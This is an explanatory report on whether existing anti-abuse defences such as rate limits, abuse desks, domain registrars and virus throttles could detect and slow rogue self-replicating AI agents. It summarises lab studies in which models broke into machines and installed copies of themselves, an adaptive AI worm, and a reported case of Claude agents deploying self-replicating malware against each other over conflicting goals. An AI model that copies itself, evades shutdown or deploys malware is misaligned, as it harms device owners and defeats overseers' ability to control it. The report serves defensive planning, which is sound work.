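# Can existing internet anti-abuse infrastructure detect and slow rogue AI agents?

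## What is a rogue autonomous agent, and which defences would it meet?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, outside the control of its developer and of any operator. "Agent" here means a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages and use online services, so it can carry out a task without a person approving each step. Unlike most agents, a rogue agent does not run under the account of someone who can stop it. Security researchers worry most about rogue agents that also copy themselves from computer to computer, because switching off one copy leaves the others running.

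Since the 1990s, websites, network operators, security firms and police have built extensive defences against unwanted automation, including spam, fake accounts, scrapers (programs that copy websites' content in bulk) and hijacked computers. Most of these defences predate AI agents. Whether they would detect and slow a self-copying agent depends on what kind of agent it is and what it needs from the outside world.

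Researchers usually treat rogue agents as a form of "loss of control". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that a hosting company could shut down in an afternoon would not meet this definition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a narrower term, "rogue replication", for an agent or small group of agents that copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown until a self-sustaining population is running without anyone's authorisation.

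Some losses of control would never reach the public internet's defences. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that oversteps its task inside the organisation that deployed it, using access the organisation granted. An outside defender has nothing to block in that case, so this report's question does not cover it.

### Three cases that call for different defences

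A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer.

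A weight-carrying replicator brings or downloads its own weights and runs them on each new machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in this sense, as deploying a complete working replica, with weights, code and supporting software, without human supervision. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, built a chain of such replicas in the laboratory, and each finished copy depended on nothing outside its own machine. The largest model they copied had about 119 gigabytes of weights and needed two high-end data-centre processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour; smaller models ran on a single processor at $1 to $2. Few computers on the internet could host either, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines that are also reachable and badly secured is probably the main bottleneck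 outside the laboratory.

An API-dependent replicator copies only its instructions and software, and calls a model that a company hosts. It can run on almost any cheap machine, but every step of its reasoning passes through a firm that can log or refuse the request. The hosted model is therefore a chokepoint, meaning a service that the agent needs and whose provider can turn it away. Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to the hosts of advanced models the most reliable structural detection point now available, though they note that customers can currently get access under a pseudonym. This detection point works for agents that need a leading commercial model, but not for a copy running open weights on its own hardware. An agent might also switch from a hosted model to open weights. When Air and colleagues tested commercial models, which cannot copy their own weights, the models installed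 an open-weight model on the target machine instead.

Another case is an AI-assisted worm that a person launches. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, and adding a language model lets it look for weaknesses its author never listed. Technically, it could be the same as either replicator, but there is a person behind it who has a purpose and perhaps a bank account, and whom police can arrest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that loss of control could begin with people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. If the person who launched a worm can no longer call it back, the worm has become a rogue agent, though outside observers may see no change.

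### What an agent needs, and who guards it

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides autonomous replication into earning money, acquiring computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. A rogue agent needs computers to run on, accounts, money and a network connection, and different defenders protect each of these.

A rogue agent can get computers by renting them or by breaking into them. Cloud companies check new customers at sign-up and run abuse desks, teams that receive complaints about rented machines and can shut them down. If an agent breaks into a machine, defending it is up to the owner, who often has a security firm's software installed to raise an alarm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes renting in its tests of AI models. The task list in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has one task that involves opening a cloud account, with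 simulated email and text-message verification, and another that involves going through a simple identity check of the kind financial firms use.

Outside the cloud, email services, code-sharing sites and online marketplaces also require accounts, and each website is responsible for its own defences. It can set a rate limit, which caps how many requests or connections one source may make in a given time. It can show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It can also buy bot management, a service that scores visitors by address, software and behaviour and then admits, challenges or blocks them. Many sites leave this work to a content delivery network, a company that answers requests from its own servers around the world and filters traffic before it reaches the site. Because the company monitors many sites at once, it can spot patterns that no single site would.

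An agent that pays for machines or for a hosted model has to get past the checks run by payment firms, banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. An agent that runs its own weights entirely on hijacked machines might need very little money.

An internet provider or hosting company assigns each connection an IP address, a number that tells other machines where to send their replies. The address belongs to the connection rather than to a person, so a whole household or office may share one, and someone else may have it next week. Defenders still rely on addresses, counting requests from each one and exchanging lists of those that have sent spam. Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012) observe in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* that a bad reputation can stay with an address after it has passed to an innocent user. Abusers can exploit the weak link between address and person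 by using a residential proxy, which relays their traffic through a household's connection so that it seems to come from that household.

Internet providers carry the traffic of infected home computers and know which customer to warn. Livingood and colleagues recommend that providers detect infections, notify the customer and help with the repair.

An agent that wants a stable place on the web, or a way for its copies to find one another, may also need a domain name. Registrars sell these names, and registries keep the master list for each ending, such as .com. Both work under contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates the naming system. Amendments from April 2024 require them to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that a name is being used for malware, botnets, phishing or certain related abuses. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* gives the example of a registrar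 that suspends a newly registered domain hosting a fake bank page within two business days. In its other example, the phishing page is on a car dealer's established domain, and the registrar only contacts the owner because suspension would also take down the dealer's email and all its franchisees' pages.

### Detecting, slowing and removing

Gruetzemacher gives the usual order of incident response as detection, verification, containment, eradication and recovery. When judging existing defences, it helps to distinguish between noticing an agent, slowing its spread and removing its copies.

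A defence may detect, slow or remove a threat without doing all three. A rate limit slows every visitor, including an agent that nobody has noticed. A sinkhole is a server to which defenders redirect a botnet's traffic. It lets them count infected devices and cut those devices off from their controller, but the malware stays on each device until somebody removes it.

| Who | Detect | Slow | Remove |
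|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Visitor logs, bot management scores | Rate limits, CAPTCHAs | Close accounts |
| Content delivery networks | Patterns across many sites | Challenge or block requests on the way in | Nothing on the visitor's machine |
| Internet providers | Traffic analysis, complaints from other networks | Restrict an infected customer's connection | Help the customer clean the device |
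| Cloud companies | Abuse reports, odd usage or billing | Sign-up checks, quotas | Shut down the rented machine |
| Companies hosting AI models | Usage logs | Rate limits per customer | Cancel access for every copy on an account |
| Registrars and registries | Abuse reports, own monitoring | Suspend a domain name | Nothing on the machines behind it |
| Security firms | Malware analysis, sensors on clients' machines | Blocklists, sinkholes | Clean clients' machines |
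| Police and courts | Investigation | Seize servers and domains | Arrest the people in charge |

A provider that waits for several confirmations of an infection gives the malicious program time to do damage, but one that acts on a hunch troubles innocent customers. Livingood and colleagues want few false alarms but advise telling the customer when in doubt. Removal is even harder than detection, and they warn that attempts often fail or only partly succeed. The only way to be sure is generally to wipe the machine and reinstall everything, they say, though even that doesn't remove some malware. Partial removal is less useful against a self-copying program because a surviving copy can start again. Gruetzemacher likewise says that lifting containment before the threat is eliminated puts defenders back where they started.

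### What the designers expected to face

Defenders developed much of this machinery to fight botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices that take orders from a common controller through a command-and-control server. Early botnets often used public chat channels to send these orders, and Livingood and colleagues recall that they were easy to shut down once defenders had found the server. Botnet operators responded by using encryption and having infected machines pass orders to each other, and defenders came to rely more on spotting unusual behaviour. Many takedowns, in which police, courts and companies act together to seize or disable the infrastructure behind abuse, still target the command channel.

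Behavioural detection relies on bots acting alike. In *BotSniffer*, Gu and colleagues (2008) looked for command-and-control traffic without prior knowledge of the malicious program or its server. Their method works because bots in one botnet run the same pre-programmed routines, and so tend to do similar things at similar times. AI agents may be less uniform. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, the copies transferred their files by several different methods and set themselves up differently each time. Copies of one model with the same instructions probably still share some habits, and Bollinger and colleagues list recurring preferences in domains, wording and cloud providers among the traces worth looking for, though they rate the feasibility of finding them only as medium. Copies may well differ in their network traffic while remaining alike in subtler ways, but nobody has yet tested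 this on agents in the wild.

The designers also assumed that a human would be in charge. Livingood and colleagues write of a "bot master", and ICANN's definition of a botnet requires a "remote attacker". An agent that decides for itself needs no orders and so no command-and-control server. Under ICANN's rules, an agent on a hijacked computer would presumably still count as malware, whoever controls it, but one on a machine it had rented, using a domain it had paid for, might fit none of the listed abuses until it started phishing or spreading malicious software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds that defence planning has similarly concentrated on human adversaries. Bollinger and colleagues add that investigators usually work through an adversary's associates, motives and communications, and an AI agent offers none of these. Investigators could still trace an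 agent to the company that built it and the deployment it came from, though this becomes harder as the agent acquires machines of its own.

The other assumption is that abusers seek profit, which is sound for ordinary abuse. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed three months of spam through to the sale and made over 100 purchases from the advertised sites. They found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software. Such findings let defenders target payments instead of messages, because a spammer who cannot get paid has no reason to continue. A rogue agent would want money only to cover its running costs, so cutting its income might leave it short of resources without removing its reason to continue. Grey and Segerie argue that copies which earn more and hide better would crowd out the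 rest, which would restore something like a profit motive through selection. Their argument rests on evolutionary reasoning, not on observations of any agent population.

These assumptions hold better in some of the three cases than in others. A criminal's AI-assisted worm fits them fairly well, since police can look for the person who hopes to gain from it, even if the worm takes no orders after launch. The API-dependent replicator has no human controller, but its copies all have to reach a hosted model, which gives defenders a central point much as a command-and-control server does. For the weight-carrying replicator, defenders are left with the physical signs of running a model, such as very large file transfers and busy graphics processors. Air and colleagues note that both are routine wherever people run AI systems professionally.

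## How close are AI systems to spreading by themselves?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into a computer and installed a working copy of their model, which then did the same to another machine. Two research teams demonstrated this whole cycle in 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, demonstrated part of it on cheap household devices. All three teams made their target machines easy to enter, so their results are good evidence that agents can copy themselves but much weaker evidence of how they would fare against working defences.

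### From separate skills to a complete copy

In 2025, UK AISI tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that splits self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and installing a copy on it. The models did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines afterwards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. AISI cautioned that a model might pass every task and still fail to combine the steps.

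Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. In most runs, an agent started on one isolated machine and had to break into another, which ran a small web application with one planted, easily exploited flaw. The agent then had to install a complete model there. The team counted a run as successful once the new model answered requests.

Open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models installed the largest Qwen model. The number at the end of each Qwen model's name below is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

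| Model | What it installed | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
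| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate drops to 15%, while Opus 4.6's drops only to 72%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so current models could probably do better on the same test than the table shows.

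Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers the models' improvement over time to be the new part. Most of that improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and started a working model in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and had a model working in 29. The newer model is better at moving a very large file and getting server software running. AI companies want their models to be good at such work, so they are unlikely to limit this skill.

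The rise to 81% shows little about hacking ability because the break-in was so easy. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no web application firewalls, rate limits, intrusion detection or security software on the machine. The experiment therefore left out nearly all the defences this report examines. Each target also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do, and the agent knew the target's address from the start.

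The team also tested whether copies could make further copies. They placed Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine and gave it one instruction. Without further human help, it spread through three more machines from different cloud providers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team stopped it while the last copy was still able to continue. This model produced a working copy in only a third of its runs against a single target, so an unbroken chain of three is possible but probably not typical. With the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, although the targets also differed.

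Palisade also published a simulator that projects how many copies such rates would produce. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Claude Opus, assuming targets never run out. That is about what one would get if every copy made an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time. The simulator has settings for the number of targets, network speed, time allowed and success rate, but it does not include a defender who removes copies.

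However, Opus installed copies of a Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. At that rate, the same twelve hours would yield about 16 copies. The 13,000 figure is best read as an upper limit for a future open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that was given no prior information about the network it was released into, whereas Air and colleagues told their agent which machine to attack. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices, and gave each machine a type of weakness common in company networks. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, it identified 31 vulnerabilities,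 gained high-level control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The team has not disclosed which model it was, but Scientific American reports that anyone can download it. When the worm captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only its own software, which sent queries to a captured machine that could run the model.

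A copy on a weak device therefore resembles an API-dependent replicator, except that another infected machine hosts the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that AI companies' refusals and rate limits are irrelevant to such a worm, and that no single machine controls it. They are right about the first point, but the second probably depends on the network. Where only a few machines have graphics processors, many copies would have to rely on them, and a defender who cleaned those machines would leave the other copies without a model.

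Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. WannaCry, which spread to hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. The Toronto worm devised an approach for each machine and tried another if the first failed. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. If an owner patches one flaw, a worm like this can look for another. Owners would also have less time to patch a newly announced flaw before it was used against them.

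Earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues think those models lacked technical knowledge more than judgement, so they built software that gave the model relevant facts and kept track of what it had discovered. If they are right, tests that use general-purpose software, such as Palisade's, understate what a determined person could get a small model to do.

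Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, notes that the worm had some ready-made tools for copying itself, the step that Palisade's agents found hardest. He puts its success rates at about 80% for detecting a vulnerability, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying itself, or about 37% for all three in sequence. The worm presumably reached more than 37% of the network because it had a week to keep trying.

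Palisade made entry easy but left the agents to work out the installation. The Toronto team made entry more varied but helped with the installation, so neither experiment tested both steps under demanding conditions. Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave their worm no way to hide its tracks or reduce its network traffic, so a criminal's version would probably be harder to notice.

### Household devices

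Both of these experiments depended on machines with powerful graphics processors, which limits where such a replicator could run. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) presented Anthropic's tests of whether one could run on much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes (small devices that connect a television to the internet).

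*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little to hold the model, but together the boxes could run it slowly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. They placed an agent on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models that Zhou and Freeman expect to run on household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual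 steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

One of those small models, with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), an account by a security firm, it installed a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The test therefore measured whether a small agent could prepare an unfamiliar device to run AI, which is only one necessary part of self-replication. As with Palisade's commercial models, the installed model was not a copy of the installer and might be less able to continue the process.

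Nolan reports that when the small agents left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a spreading population of agents could get better at handling a common device as it encountered more of them. Red Code reports that advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference to the 9-billion-parameter agent's performance.

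Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies of a replicator on such devices might double in a matter of days if nobody removed any. They also forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on their test by the end of 2026 if they continue to improve at their past rate. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. As of early December 2026, the forecast period had a few weeks left. Even if small models match that score on time, the test is simplified, and an agent would still have to find real devices, get into them and stay there while their owners used them.

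### Weights, memory and traffic

A model's size limits where it can run and how quickly it can be copied. Its file grows with the number of parameters and the precision at which each is stored. Palisade's largest model had 122 billion parameters and took up 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. At the same precision, a 9-billion-parameter model would need about 9 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 13 hours to send the larger file and about an hour to send the smaller one. A copy can avoid the slow upload by downloading its weights from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did, but it then depends on that site.

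After receiving the file, a computer must also hold the weights in memory while it runs the model, so Palisade's replicators could run only on servers with high-end processors. Dividing a model among many cheap devices avoids the memory limit, but the devices must then pass intermediate results to one another whenever the model produces text. If someone unplugs one device, the model presumably stops until another device takes over its piece. Household devices are switched off and moved far more often than servers, so a replicator made of them would need spare copies of each piece.

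Slow hardware also slows reasoning, so an agent running on it takes a long time to install its next copy. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimate that preparing a device takes 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter one. Those figures fit the doubling time of days. Palisade's agents, working between well-connected servers, took 30 to 60 minutes per copy. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant, and conclude that copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them.

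With present models, a replicator needs scarce and expensive machines to spread quickly. If it runs on common household devices, it spreads slowly enough to give defenders days to respond. This trade-off is weakening as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one processor, did better in Palisade's test than the older 122-billion-parameter model, which needed two. Qwen3.6-35B made working copies in 13% of runs, while its predecessor of the same size made none. Similar progress among 9-billion-parameter models would make cheap devices more useful to a replicator without any change in the hardware.

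A replicator on household devices might also be easier to recognise than one in a data centre, where large file transfers and busy processors are routine. Red Code recommends watching for large model transfers, unexpected communication between devices and long-running AI workloads on consumer products. Large downloads are a weak sign, since a TV box downloads many gigabytes of video in normal use. Large uploads from a TV box, or constant exchanges with fourteen others, would be harder to explain. Most households have no security team to watch for these signs, so the internet provider is most likely to see such traffic.

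API-dependent replicators avoid nearly all of these limits. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about agents built with software such as OpenClaw, points out that these agents are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. That is more than two million times smaller than the weights Palisade's agents copied, and could move between machines in less than a second. The agent would still depend on whoever hosts its model. The discussion of takedowns covers how much control this gives defenders.

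### Would an agent start copying itself unprompted?

In all three sets of experiments, researchers instructed the agents to spread. The results therefore show what an agent can do when someone wants it to replicate, as a criminal launching a worm would. The risk from an agent that escapes on its own initiative also depends on whether it would try to replicate, and the evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and came under operational pressure.

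Anthropic has since found related behaviour in a test of conflicting goals. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and assigned them to translate a shared program into a different programming language. Given competing objectives, the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. They were using the malware in a dispute over a task, not copying their own weights to escape control. Still, the result suggests that an agent may use self-copying programs to pursue an ordinary goal, even if it isn't trying to survive.

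Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned of a persistent botnet in September 2026. The next month, the company published the household-device results in a post quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). In the post, the company urged people to make systems harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay".

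Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, rejected that reading of the evidence. Nolan reports his objections that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password or login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its main claim. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less new than it seems.

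Kurtzer's first two objections are reasons to doubt that AI models are about to start spreading of their own accord, but they have little force against a criminal's worm, because the criminal would also launch the agent and tell it to spread. His third objection, about the missing logins, applies in both cases and is the most serious. Unprotected devices certainly exist, but how far a replicator could get depends on how many are reachable from the internet, open to an intruder and able to run even part of a model. Anthropic's test began with devices that were already open to the agent, so it cannot be used to estimate that number. Kurtzer is also right that no small model completed the whole process, although GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials make it hard to assume the missing step is far off.

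## Can rate limits slow a program that spreads itself?

Rate limits can slow a self-copying program, and in laboratory tests in 2003 one design stopped some of the fastest worms within a second. That design detected machines that contacted many unfamiliar addresses in quick succession. The AI agents that Air and colleagues tested took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy and already had their target's address, so a limit on new contacts would have had little effect on them. A limit may still slow agents that have to search for targets enough for defenders to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

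### How the limits work

The simplest rate limit uses a fixed window. The operator counts each source's requests over a set period, such as one minute, refuses any beyond the limit, and resets the count when the next period begins. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a limit of this general type on the commands an AI agent can run on its user's computer. In a test with a limit of 30 commands in 60 seconds, the software allowed the first 30 and refused the next five. A fixed window can let through nearly twice its limit in a few seconds if one burst comes just before the count resets and another just after. A sliding window prevents this by always counting requests over the last 60 seconds.

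A token bucket allows short bursts of requests but caps the long-run average rate. Each source can hold up to B tokens and regains r tokens per second. Each request uses one token, and a source with none left must wait. Over t seconds, a source can therefore make at most B + rt requests. With a limit of ten tokens and a refill of one per second, it could send ten requests at once but no more than 70 in a minute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one bucket for all agents that use the same API key, the credential that identifies a customer's software to the company hosting a model.

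The operator also has to choose a limit and a counting period. Jung et al. (2008) explain that no single setting suits everyone, because a web browser opens many connections at once to load a page, while a program for logging in to a server behaves differently. A short period causes false alarms when a legitimate program has a burst of activity, and a long one delays the response to a fast worm until it is too late.

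### Where the limits sit

A limit on the infected machine acts before any traffic leaves, but a program that has taken over the machine may be able to switch the limit off. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, pointed out that viruses already commonly disabled antivirus software, and argued for building limits into network equipment instead. Guan and colleagues applied the same principle to their AI-driven worm, which rewrote its own code several times after failing to break in or copy itself. They kept their safeguards outside the virtual machines it ran on, starting with a filter that blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

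An internet provider can limit a customer's connections without relying on any software in the customer's home, but a website can limit only the requests that reach it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites limit AI agents by default instead of blocking them, and give anonymous agents the same free, capped access as anonymous people. A rogue agent that made only a few requests to each site would stay under that cap.

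Companies that host AI models limit how much each customer can use them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic caps the number of requests and the amount of input and output text per minute, separately for each class of model. Its hosted agent service has its own limits of 300 "create" requests and 600 "read" requests a minute for each organisation. Limits this high may help to share out computing capacity, but they would hardly restrict a small population of agents.

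A customer-wide limit can slow an API-dependent replicator if all the copies use one account, because they then share one allowance. As an invented example, suppose that making a copy took 200 requests and the account allowed 50 a minute. The population could then add at most one copy every four minutes, however many copies it already had, so its growth would be linear instead of exponential. The effect lasts only as long as the copies share an account, so the hosting company's sign-up checks are at least as important as its rate limits. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to other software, counts requests by credential and network address together, so that someone with a stolen key cannot quickly extract large amounts of data.

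### How quickly must defenders remove copies?

A simple model of the early phase of an outbreak, when targets are still plentiful, shows how a rate limit can help. If each copy makes new copies at an average rate b and defenders remove each copy at an average rate d, a population that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × e^((b − d)t) after time t. The population shrinks only if d is greater than b.

The doubling time T is how long the population takes to double when nobody removes copies, so b = (ln 2)/T. The average copy survives for 1/d, so the population shrinks only if this survival time is less than T/(ln 2), or about 1.44 doubling times.

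The two rows below are illustrations, not forecasts, and use doubling times suggested by experiments with AI replicators. The first row uses three days, based on Anthropic's estimate of "days" for household devices. The second uses 53 minutes, based on Palisade's projection of 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or about 13.7 doublings.

| Illustration | Doubling time | The average copy must survive for less than | The same, if a limit makes copying ten times slower |
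|---|---|---|---|
| Household devices | 3 days | 4.3 days | 43 days |
| Palisade's simulator | 53 minutes | 76 minutes | 13 hours |

The second row uses Claude Opus 4.6's success rate. At the 19% rate of the Qwen model it installed, the doubling time would be about three hours and the average copy would have to be removed within 4.3 hours.

A rate limit lowers the copying rate b but not the removal rate d, so it cannot shrink the population without some removal. But it can make slow removal good enough. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to Mandiant. That is too slow for a population that doubles every three days, but it would probably be fast enough if a limit slowed copying tenfold. In the faster illustration, even a tenfold slowdown would leave defenders only half a day.

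The survival time in this model is an average, so a few long-lived copies can raise it greatly. If owners cleaned nine machines in ten after one day but the tenth stayed infected for 60 days, the average would be 6.9 days and the household population would keep growing. Records of botnet takedowns include some measured cleanup rates that can be compared with these thresholds.

Chance also matters when there are only a few copies. If defenders remove copies half as fast as they appear, there is still a 50% chance that a single starting copy and all its descendants will die out. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies similar mathematics to an agent that asks permission to start further agents. If each agent gets approval for at most one new agent on average, the population eventually dies out. Above that level, it may grow without end unless there is a cap on the total number of agents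 ever started. A total cap is stricter than a rate limit, which resets every minute. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) uses total caps in its experiments, allowing an agent at most 100 calls to a model and 400 to other tools per task. Whoever runs the agent has to enforce these caps, so they would not work once an agent was running on its own machines.

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had patched more than three weeks earlier. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) tracked the worm mainly by recording unsolicited connections to a large block of addresses used for research. Each infected machine tried about 11 random addresses a second, and at its peak the worm was infecting more than 2,000 machines a minute.

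Code Red's population doubled every 37 minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which is faster than even the optimistic projection for Claude Opus. By the model above, defenders would have had to remove the average copy within 53 minutes, but owners took days or weeks. Moore and colleagues surveyed the affected machines and found that the number with the patch rose by about 1.5% a day in late July. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm began spreading again on 1 August.

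Restarting a computer removed Code Red but left the flaw in place, and many machines caught the worm again while their owners were installing the patch. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this kind of reinfection for attacks that pass from one AI agent to another. In the model, people clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle, and those agents can then be infected again. The outbreak never ends, and the infected share settles at roughly 95% to 97% of agents. This result depends heavily on the 5% cleaning rate, which is a guess.

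The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of those vulnerable within ten minutes. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and did not need to wait for a reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. Within about three minutes, all the copies together were trying more than 55 million a second.

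Many networks began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour. The traffic was easy to recognise and blocking it disrupted almost nothing else, so this was close to an ideal case for filtering. Yet Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected by then.

A program that carries its own model weights could not spread like the Slammer worm, because the weights are too large. The largest model in Palisade's tests is about 300 million times the size of Slammer. Programs that instead reach a model through an API are much closer in size to the old worms. An OpenClaw agent's text files total 50 kilobytes, slightly less than the Nimda worm of 2001. Such an agent would spend most of its time working out how to get into the next machine, and a limit on network connections does not slow that work.

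### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson (2002), a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed an automatic limit that would react faster than people could. Williamson had noticed that ordinary computers make new connections fairly slowly and often return to machines they have contacted recently. An infected computer instead contacts as many different machines as it can.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that checks every outgoing connection. The throttle keeps a list of the last five machines contacted and immediately allows connections to them. When the list is full, connections to any other machine join a queue, and the throttle releases one destination per second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

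If a worm makes 20 attempts a second and the throttle releases about one, the queue should fill in a little over five seconds. In the test, the queue filled in 5.4 seconds, and the worm made five connections. The throttle stopped Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version adapted to Slammer's type of traffic stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds, before it made any connections. Mistakes do little harm, because a legitimate program that makes a few extra connections usually suffers only a short delay.

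The throttle was much less effective when only some machines had it. Without it, Nimda took just over 20 minutes to infect all 16 machines on a test network. Installing it on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With three-quarters covered, the worm infected only about half the machines in 20 minutes and still had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. The worm could not spread when every machine had the throttle. The throttle did not protect a machine from infection, and the machines without it were enough to keep the outbreak going.

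This gives owners little reason to install a throttle, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Twycross and Williamson call the approach "seemingly altruistic". ITBusiness.ca reported at the time that the throttle was not yet a product and that Williamson did not know whether it would become one.

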